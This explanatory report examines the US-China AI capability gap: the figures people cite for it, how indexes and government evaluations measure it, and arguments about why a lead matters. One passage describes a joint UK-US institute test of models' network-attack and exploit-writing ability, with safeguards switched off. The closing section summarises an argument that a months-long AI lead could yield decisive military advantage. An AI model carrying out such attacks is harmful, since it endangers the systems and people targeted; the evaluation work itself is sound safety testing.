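# The AI capability gap between the United States and China as an argument in strategy

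## Background: the claim that one country is ahead in AI

The AI capability gap between the United States and China is the difference between the two countries' best artificial intelligence systems. People state it as a lag in months, a difference in test scores, or a difference in resources such as chips. Much writing on strategy uses a figure for this gap to argue for a policy. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden from 2021 to 2025, gave one such figure at a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026. He said the United States "still holds a material lead at the frontier" and that the lead "nets out to probably somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The frontier here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

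Sullivan's number is a common one. Volz and Metz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead, though they added that this figure oversimplifies the relationship. R. David Edelman, who runs a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in a June Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), that the answer depends on whom you ask: "Three months, six months, 18 months." Four days after Sullivan's talk, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the difference in performance between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

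A six-month gap and a 3 percent gap could describe the same pair of models, but converting one into the other requires an assumption about how fast scores rise. The result also depends on the date of the comparison. In July 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, third in the world. By mid-September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

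Sullivan credited the American lead largely to compute, the chips and processing capacity that laboratories use to train and run AI models. He said that China produces only about 4 percent as many chips as the American designer Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. The lower figure is relevant when comparing what China can make, and the higher one when comparing what Chinese laboratories can use. Ylli Bajraktari, who shared the stage with Sullivan, agreed that American models are ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

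### Who makes the claim

American officials often claim that the United States is ahead of China in AI. The Brookings podcast opens with clips of President Donald Trump saying "We are leading China by a lot", Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying the Chinese "are trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

Chinese officials, at least in public, reject the idea that AI is a contest. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry told reporters in June that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) summarises an interview in which Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, preferred "a race of catching up with one another". He gave the interview a week after President Xi Jinping's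 September visit to the United States, during which the two governments held their first AI Dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Diplomats' public statements are weak evidence of what a government wants, and ABC News notes that top Chinese leaders have also called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance.

The main American companies building AI systems are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and the leading Chinese ones include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Several of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire judged Kimi K3 the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese model. The companies also take part in the debate about the gap. In an essay imagining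 the contest in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that they have a substantial lead in compute and should avoid squandering it.

A fairly small group of commissions and think tanks sits between governments and companies, and the same people appear in it repeatedly. Bajraktari led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, and now runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on American technological competitiveness. Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, chaired the Commission. Patel (2024) reported that in November 2024 Schmidt told the same Harvard forum that the United States was falling behind China, a year after saying there that it was ahead. Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of US-China relations, moderated both that event and Sullivan's. Tarun Chhabra worked at Georgetown's Center for Security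 and Emerging Technology and then in the Biden White House, and by December 2025 he was testifying to the Senate for Anthropic.

If five people in this field say "six months", their agreement is probably weaker evidence than five separate measurements would be, though that doesn't mean any of them is wrong.

### From 2017 to 2026

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American fear of losing to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon began using that fear. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

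According to The Washington Times (2021), a defence bill of the same year created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members were chosen by members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce. The 15 commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The commission's *Final Report*, delivered in March 2021 and echoed in much later writing, says China has "the might, talent, and ambition" to surpass the United States in AI within a decade if trends do not change.

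The Commission was less definite about the size of the gap. In the chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, it acknowledged that the leading indexes generally placed the United States ahead, but said "the gap is closing quickly". In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas" and a leader in some applications. The Commission still opposed cutting all research and commercial ties, and it wanted a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on emerging technologies.

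Under Biden, some officials came to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. In October 2022 the administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Trump's officials also treated AI as a race, but at least some of them defined winning differently. In the view that shaped the 2025 AI Action Plan, winning means getting the world to run on American technology.

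Transformer argues that technology companies promoted the story because it helped them get defence contracts or fight regulation, and it documents many instances. It also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, backed two of the think tanks in its account. But companies can profit from a true claim as easily as from a false one, so their motive is weak evidence about the gap. Edelman gives a more mixed verdict in the podcast, calling the race "more instrumentalized" in the United States and "more baked into the dynamic" in China.

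### Competition, race, arms race, cold war

People often use four phrases for the AI rivalry between the United States and China as if they meant the same thing. "AI competition" is the mildest, since countries can compete for decades without anyone winning and can cooperate while they do. "AI race" implies that someone can win. This report uses "race framing" to mean describing AI development as a contest between states that one of them can win. "AI arms race" implies that the states are competing to build a weapon, and "AI cold war" treats AI as one part of a general hostility between two blocs.

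*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review by He and Heeks, draws its main distinction between talk of competition or a race and talk of an arms race or a cold war. He and Heeks argue that the harsher terms bring in securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to national security that calls for exceptional measures. The term "cold war" also frames relations in military ideas and images, and it invites comparison with the American-Soviet conflict, including its false alarms, such as the missile gap. They trace "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in Wired.

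He and Heeks searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for the phrase "AI cold war", screened the results by headline and then by content, and kept 62 publications from 2024 or earlier. They added policy documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks, which they selected by judgment because the full set was too large to search systematically. Theirs is a narrative review, which interprets the literature without weighing it statistically. Because the search required the exact phrase, it would miss an author who wrote only of "competition". The review is therefore good evidence of what arguments exist for and against the cold-war framing, but hardly any evidence of how common that framing is among people who write about AI and China.

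The scholars who developed the idea of securitisation in the 1990s were interested in how an issue comes to count as a security matter, which happens when someone persuades an audience that it is one. The term is not an accusation, since the threat may or may not be real. He and Heeks give reasons why securitising AI could be justified: most AI has both civilian and military uses, it spreads everywhere and is harder to contain than missiles, and armed forces are already investing in it. They also report critics' view that the framing exaggerates Chinese capabilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and damages research ties and cooperation on rules. Zeng, a scholar they review, argues that China's central government also securitises AI, to mobilise local governments, companies and the public.

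The word a speaker picks does not always reveal the policy they favor, so it is safer to look at their argument. Xie speaks of a "race" but means a friendly one, while the Commission mostly wrote of "competition" and meant that America must win it.

### The gap argument in five premises

A gap argument moves from a claim about the gap to a policy meant to widen, keep or close it. Spelled out, it needs something like these premises:

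1. There is a gap of a given size and direction.
2. A lead at the frontier brings lasting power.
3. The rival is pursuing the same lead.
4. The proposed policy will improve the gap.
5. The policy's cost is lower than the cost of losing the lead.

Sullivan's six months is only a version of premise 1. How much the gap matters depends on premise 2, and people who accept the same number disagree about that. According to another Brookings commentary, countries only months apart are "for all practical purposes in a dead heat", and the rate of progress deserves as much attention as the size of the gap. Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, thinks six days would matter, because the side with the better model could use them to find and fix holes in its software before the other side attacked (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The brief advantage he describes falls far short of the strongest form of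 premise 2, decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to gain lasting dominance over all rivals.

Premise 3 tends to go unnoticed. Sullivan wrote in a Foreign Affairs essay that American policy rested for decades on the "quiet but powerful assumption" that Beijing was running the same race a few steps behind. If China mainly wants adoption, meaning the use of AI across its economy and army, then the lag in its best model measures progress towards a goal that may not be its priority. A gap argument could still hold, since a rival might change its aims later, but it would be much less urgent.

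After premises that describe the world, premise 4 predicts how a policy will change it. Chhabra (2025) stated one version when he told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Trump relied on another in May 2026, when he called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. He said "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, as Fortune (2026) reported. People familiar with the order expected it to set up a voluntary framework for the government to see AI models before release, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order asking companies to share advanced models voluntarily. The lead can hardly have changed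 much in that time, so either the text had changed or Trump had changed his mind about its effect on the lead, which is the subject of premise 4.

The 2021 Commission came unusually close to stating the whole argument, though every step can be disputed. Besides its claim about the gap, it asserted that AI advances "confer significant first-mover advantages" (premise 2) and that "China is determined to surpass us in AI leadership" (premise 3). It proposed remedies, from doubling non-defence research funding to staying two generations ahead of China in chips. On cost, Schmidt and Work called their $40 billion for research a "modest down payment" and compared it with what President Eisenhower spent on highways.

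On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the industry should slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. The next day in Ireland, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States is leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

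That answer contains premise 1, without the size of the lead, and premise 2 in about its strongest form. It also assumes that China has the same goal and that slowing down would shrink the lead. The
second assumption is less obvious than it sounds. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that anyone deciding whether to slow down needs to know what the gap would be afterwards. They divide Chinese capability into what China builds from its own chips, talent and data and what it derives from the United States, for instance through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The larger the derived share, the more a slowdown in American frontier development would slow China too.

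Trump dismissed the dangers of pressing on, saying that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". This amounts to accepting premise 5, because if the dangers are imaginary, there is nothing to weigh against pressing on. Sullivan, who also believes the United States is ahead and has given a figure for its lead, told his Harvard audience that perhaps the most important race of all is "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which each side is so intent on beating the other that neither takes the steps needed for safety.

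## How the gap between American and Chinese AI is measured

Premise 1 of a gap argument is that a gap of a given size exists. Several groups have measured the gap, and their estimates for 2026 range from a little over one month to about eight months. The groups mostly agree on which models are better, but they differ over what to count, which day to pick and which models to include.

Five kinds of measure are common. A time lag is the number of months since the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. A score difference is the gap between the two countries' best results on the same test, in points or percent. Compute figures count chips and investment figures count money, so both measure what goes into AI, and analysts have to infer capability from them. A composite scorecard combines several of these measures into an overall judgment about which country leads.

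### Time lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier during that period was American.

Measuring a lag requires a single scale for models that have taken different tests. Epoch AI built one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, so it can compare pupils who sat different papers. The index treats AI models as the pupils and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, as the questions. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the fit finds two numbers for each benchmark, the capability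 at which a model would score 50 percent and how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's place on the scale is the capability that best predicts all its results. The scale has no natural zero, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, is fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and other models are placed relative to them.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best score any Chinese model had reached by then. The lag is the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than that, counting scores within one point as equal. The longest lag was 14 months, from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model first passed it in May 2024.

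The same rule can be applied to the scores Epoch AI had published by 1 September 2026, which include Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July. K3 scored 157.33. The leading American model in February, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.22. On 5 March OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55. Its lead of 1.22 points over K3 is slightly too large for the two to count as equal. American models were therefore last level with K3 just before 5 March, so K3 was 4.4 months behind when it came out.

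The decimal place in that figure means little. If K3 had scored a quarter of a point higher, it would have counted as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, and the lag would have been 2.8 months, counted from the next American leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, in late April. The 90 percent confidence interval for K3's score is almost five points wide, and applying the same rule to the two ends of that interval gives lags of 2.8 and 5.3 months. An estimate of three to five months was probably as precise as anyone could justify that day.

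The choice of day matters as much. On 15 July, when the best Chinese model on the index was still Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the lag was 7.1 months. One Chinese release then cut it to 4.4 months overnight. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and by 1 September it had reached 5.9 months, close to the "six months or so" that Sullivan gave in October. Someone can therefore make the gap look smaller or larger by quoting it on the day of a Chinese release or the day before. From January to the start of September, the lag under this rule ranged from about 4.4 to 7.7 months, with no clear trend.

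All these lags are backward-looking. scaling01 distinguishes them from a forward-looking gap, which is the time the country behind will need to reach the other's current level. The two would be equal if both countries improved steadily at the same speed. He puts the backward gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months for July 2026. To estimate the forward gap, he uses trend lines to forecast when a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April for selected organisations only. His central estimates are between 8.5 and 9 months after that announcement, with a range of about 6.6 to 12.5 months. Although it is a forecast, the forward gap is more relevant to a government that wants to know how long a lead will last.

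### Score differences and the 2.7 percent

Stanford University's annual AI Index gave the best-known score difference of 2026. According to China Daily, the Index said the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March.

The figure is probably a ratio of ratings from Arena, a website that shows a user two anonymous answers to the same request and asks which is better. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one model is rated *d* points above another, users should prefer its answer with probability

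1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

If two models have Arena ratings of 1,503 and 1,464, the 39-point difference means the higher-rated model should win about 56 percent of comparisons. Dividing 39 by 1,464 gives the Index's figure of 2.7 percent. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce that figure to 1.6 percent (39 divided by 2,464), and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4 percent (39 divided by 464), but neither change would affect the expected win rate.

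A percentage difference makes sense only on a scale with a real zero. One runner can be 3 percent slower than another because zero seconds means no time at all, but a rating of zero on Arena has no particular meaning. The 2.7 percent therefore depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point, so the 56 percent is the figure to use.

The 56 percent figure more or less justifies "effectively closed" for what Arena measures. Someone who used both models for ordinary requests would have trouble telling which was better. But many ordinary requests are easy for both, and a vote records which answer a user liked, which may not be the correct one. The Index also says that the two countries' models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025, while the State of AI Report says that as of July no Chinese model had taken and held first place on Arena. The two statements are compatible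 if the Chinese leads were brief or on other rankings.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also publishes percentages, and they have fallen quickly. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an average gap of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. The figure was around 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Bloomberg's analysts refer to LiveBench, a ranking built from test scores, which do have a real zero but also have a ceiling. If one model gets 97 percent of the problems right and another gets 94, the gap is about 3 percent, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. That could matter a lot in a long task where one mistake ruins the result.

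*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study from the AI safety research programme SPAR, provides the most direct evidence that the measured gap depends on the method. It compares three independent metrics across 447 models and puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the metric.

On 1 September, K3 was 5.15 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the top model on the Epoch index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, 5.15 points is 4.4 months of progress. Older kinds of model improved by 6 points a year, a rate at which the same gap would be more than ten months. So when progress speeds up, the lag in months shrinks even if the gap in points stays the same.

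### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The American government runs its own comparisons through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In an evaluation of 1 May, CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

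CAISI gave the model nine benchmarks in five subjects. Two of them were not public, so developers could hardly have trained on the questions. These are the scores of DeepSeek's model and two American ones:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
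| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek's model is within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests, tying on one of them, and 33 to 39 points behind on the other three. How far behind it is overall depends mostly on how much those three tests should count.

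CAISI combined the results using a simple form of item response theory. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each problem *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the problem is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 999 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. Each additional 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a given problem by about three, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than twelve times DeepSeek's. On this scale, DeepSeek's model performs about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

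CAISI may not be neutral. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that it "likely has its own political agenda". This concern has some merit. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and NIST calls the centre a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". An agency with that mission would presumably welcome a finding that China is far behind.

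CAISI did, however, commit to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out having run the model badly. Epoch AI, which has no such mission, placed the model nearly the same, scoring DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150. CAISI seems to be right about where this model stands.

The weights are more open to dispute. CAISI counted each of the five subjects equally. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so each benchmark made up a fifth of the result, while each mathematics contest made up a fifteenth. PortBench made up half of software engineering. Together, these three benchmarks, on which DeepSeek did worst, carried half of the total weight. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a sample of the problems. Someone could defend these weights because the mathematics contests barely separate the models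 any more, but a different reasonable weighting would have produced a smaller gap.

A single model's lag may differ from the lag for China as a whole. Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 151, slightly higher than DeepSeek's model, though the error ranges overlap. By the rule described above, K2.6 was about five months behind. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore good for DeepSeek V4 Pro but perhaps a few months too long for China.

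The Decoder also points out that the gap widens in CAISI's chart but had stayed roughly constant on the index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company. The results for Kimi K3 soon confirmed that the two indexes differ on more than the trend.

### Kimi K3

Within a day or so of Moonshot announcing K3 in July, people were arguing about whether China had caught up. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

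scaling01 noticed what was missing from Moonshot's list. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or the ability to work as an agent, that is, to carry out a task in many steps using software tools. None tested long documents, hacking, biology or chemistry, and he found no serious test of mathematics. All 35 scores could be accurate and the selection would still flatter the model.

He then calculated K3's lag as 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch index. For the Epoch figure he used his own preliminary estimate of K3's score, because the official one was not yet out. The official score was almost two points higher than he expected, which puts K3's lag at the short end of his Epoch range. Two respected indexes, applied to the same model in the same week, therefore gave lags that differ by a factor of about three or four.

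His explanation is that the indexes measure different things. Tests of agents and short programming tasks make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, whose makers set the weights by hand. He considers it a measure of everyday usefulness. The Epoch index accounts for how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, so success on harder benchmarks raises a model's score more. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. He favors the Epoch index, though a company choosing a model to handle its paperwork might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis index. His preference makes sense for arguments about national power, where the hardest tasks presumably matter most.

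K3 was further behind on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, tested the model's ability to attack a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable American models did so six and seven times. In a second test, the models tried to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The most serious kind of attack lets an outsider run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models produced such attacks for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 produced none.

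The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the public versions would do worse. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results are therefore a fair comparison of what the models can do, but a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with each one. The institutes also warn that their overall hacking score for K3 is based only on the 41 V8 problems.

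According to scaling01, K3 led every other model, including Fable 5, in a contest for building attractive web pages. It also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is useful for AI research. In July 2026, Chinese AI was therefore level or slightly ahead in some skills and more than seven months behind in others.

### Developers' scores and models kept private

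Developers tend to report higher benchmark scores for their models than independent testers do. SPAR compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with a confidence interval from 3.5 to 6.6. That difference is about as large as many estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models, so comparing self-reported scores from one country with independent scores from the other could make a gap appear or disappear.

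SPAR found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers in this respect, although people often suspect Chinese companies in particular. Its 194 cases were spread over many models, so it could have missed a modest difference, but the data give no reason to discount Chinese scores more heavily than American ones. DeepSeek's case fits with this. Its self-reported results made V4 Pro look about six months more advanced than CAISI's did, yet CAISI got the same score when it repeated one of DeepSeek's tests. The difference came mainly from which tests each reported.

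A second distortion works in the other direction, because laboratories finish models before they release them and hardly release some at all. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February. The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months later. Any lag measured from public release dates leaves out that interval.

A forum post from the spring, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, measures the gap both by when models were released and by when companies had them. Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored slightly higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The post calls that a gap of less than two months, though by the release dates that Epoch AI lists it was about two and a half. But Anthropic already had Mythos in February, whereas Moonshot had probably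 finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it. The post therefore puts the true gap at around six months.

This correction is larger than most of the disagreements between indexes and the hardest to check, because nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows what they hold back. If they hold back only a few weeks' work because they need attention and customers quickly, published lags are too short. scaling01 thinks so, and would add perhaps another month to the lag because American companies test more thoroughly for safety before release. If a Chinese laboratory had a much stronger unreleased model, published lags would be too long, and outsiders would probably not find out until the model appeared.

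### Chips, money and use

The gap looks very different at other layers of the technology. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, an online journal on national security law, the United States controls about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14 percent. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls China's deficit in computing power "large and growing" but adds that the country's talent, energy and data give its developers the resources to rival American ones.

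Such shares depend on whose chips are counted, as the difference between Sullivan's 4 percent and 40 percent shows. A count of the hardware inside China leaves out machines that Chinese companies rent abroad, and official trade figures leave out smuggled chips.

Even an exact count of computing capacity would not show how good the models are. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. If the estimates are roughly right, Moonshot used about a sixteenth of the computation and ended up five points lower on the index, or about four months behind at the recent rate of progress. Catching up takes less computation than leading, partly because of distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one.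 Training is also only one use of chips. A country with five times the capacity can run far more copies of its models for far more people, which no benchmark of a single model measures.

Investment is an even looser measure. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. That figure is planned rather than actual spending, and companies choose what to count as AI to suit themselves. Equal budgets also would not mean equal resources, because a dollar buys less computing power for a company that cannot legally order the best chips.

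Measures of use can put Chinese models ahead of American ones. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model in the 30 days to early October 2026, China Daily reports. It handled about 85 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A model from Z.ai was third, and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had two in the top ten. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and tend to care about price. Its figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they show that Chinese models are popular with OpenRouter's developers but are weak evidence about the whole market.

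The choice of layer favours one side or the other because the two countries have focused on different things. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes the leading American laboratories as concentrating on frontier models that need enormous computing power, and China as organising around open models and rapid deployment. Comparing each country's best model therefore judges both countries on what the American laboratories have prioritised.

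Composite scorecards are meant to solve this by covering everything. Bajraktari's Special Competitive Studies Project publishes gaps analyses and a scorecard of this sort. The total on a scorecard depends on how much weight each category gets. If one country leads in models and chips and the other in energy and adoption, equal weights produce a draw. Counting chips double puts the first country ahead, while counting adoption double favors the second. The measurements can't determine the weights, because the weights express a view about what makes a country powerful, which is premise 2 of the gap argument. A reader using a scorecard as evidence for premise 1 should look at the separate rows and disregard the total.

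### Readings since September 2026

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published one of the autumn's new estimates on 15 September. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla put the gap at 4.4 months. Mozilla used data from METR, which measures the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. scaling01 estimates that this length has been doubling about every four months for software work, so a 4.4-month lag means that the leading models can handle tasks roughly twice as long as the trailing models can. The same gap was three points on the Artificial Analysis index, so how large it seems depends heavily on the measure.

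Mozilla compared open-weight models with closed ones, but the headline presented the result as a gap between China and the United States. The two comparisons are similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, but there are exceptions, such as Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offered only as an online service. Epoch AI also estimates the gap between open and closed models, with an average of four months since January 2026, which is easy to confuse with its seven-month average for the gap between the two countries. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

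Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave the shortest recent estimate. He told China Daily, a state-run newspaper, that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. His current figure is within the range of published measurements, but his earlier one is harder to believe because the lag on the Epoch index never exceeded 14 months after the start of 2023. Starting from such a high figure makes China's progress in closing the gap look more dramatic than it was.

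The longest estimate came at the end of November, when Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote of Chinese models falling up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. "May" and "up to" make nine months an outer limit, so it does not conflict with a measured lag of six months, and averaging the two would be a mistake.

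### What holds on every measure

The best American model is ahead of the best Chinese one on every overall measure of capability from 2026, including CAISI's and the indexes on which the gap is smallest. Chinese models have come first on particular tests, but those tests don't measure overall capability.

Every current method puts Chinese AI months behind American AI, but less than two years behind. Correcting for unreleased models might add three or four months to the published lags, but most would still be under a year.

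Chinese models come closest to American ones on well-known public tests with clear right answers, and are furthest behind on hacking, unfamiliar puzzles and research mathematics. CAISI, the British institute and scaling01 all found roughly this pattern using different tests. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, similarly told China Daily that Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and the use of tools. The United States also has more computing power. By Sullivan's figure, China has 40 percent as much, which gives the United States about two and a half times China's total. By any lower estimate of China's share, the United States has several times as much.

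Whether the gap is widening or narrowing depends on the measure. Bloomberg's percentages fell by four-fifths within the year, the lines on CAISI's chart moved apart, and the lag on the Epoch index rose and fell without settling. scaling01 extrapolated the July 2026 trends on two indexes that covered largely the same models. In his projections, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on one index and never do on the other.

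## Why a lead is said to matter, and how long one lasts

Most published estimates put Chinese models less than a year behind American ones. Premise 2 of a gap argument is that such a lead brings lasting power, but people who accept it mean different things by power. Some expect the leader to dominate every rival permanently. Others expect much smaller gains in markets, technical standards and military strength. A lead also appeals to people who worry about safety, because a country that is ahead can slow down without falling behind. Six months could be long enough for some of these purposes but not others.

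### Decisive strategic advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that a lead in AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A country with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, could run billions of automated scientists and engineers, with many of them working on weapons. He expects this to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a country only a few years ahead would face rivals whose weapons were decades out of date.

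His example is the Gulf War of 1991. He puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq.

The analogy depends on how fast technology advances during the lead. If a century of progress takes a decade, a lead of two or three years is equivalent to the 20 to 30 years of technology that separated the coalition from Iraq. At the same rate, a six-month lead is equivalent to only five years. Being five years ahead in every weapon at once would be a serious advantage, but it would not produce another Gulf War. Aschenbrenner does think that "mere months" could be decisive if AI improves so fast that a few months separate roughly human-level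 systems from vastly superhuman ones. The leader might then use hacking to disable armed forces with older technology before it had built any new weapons.

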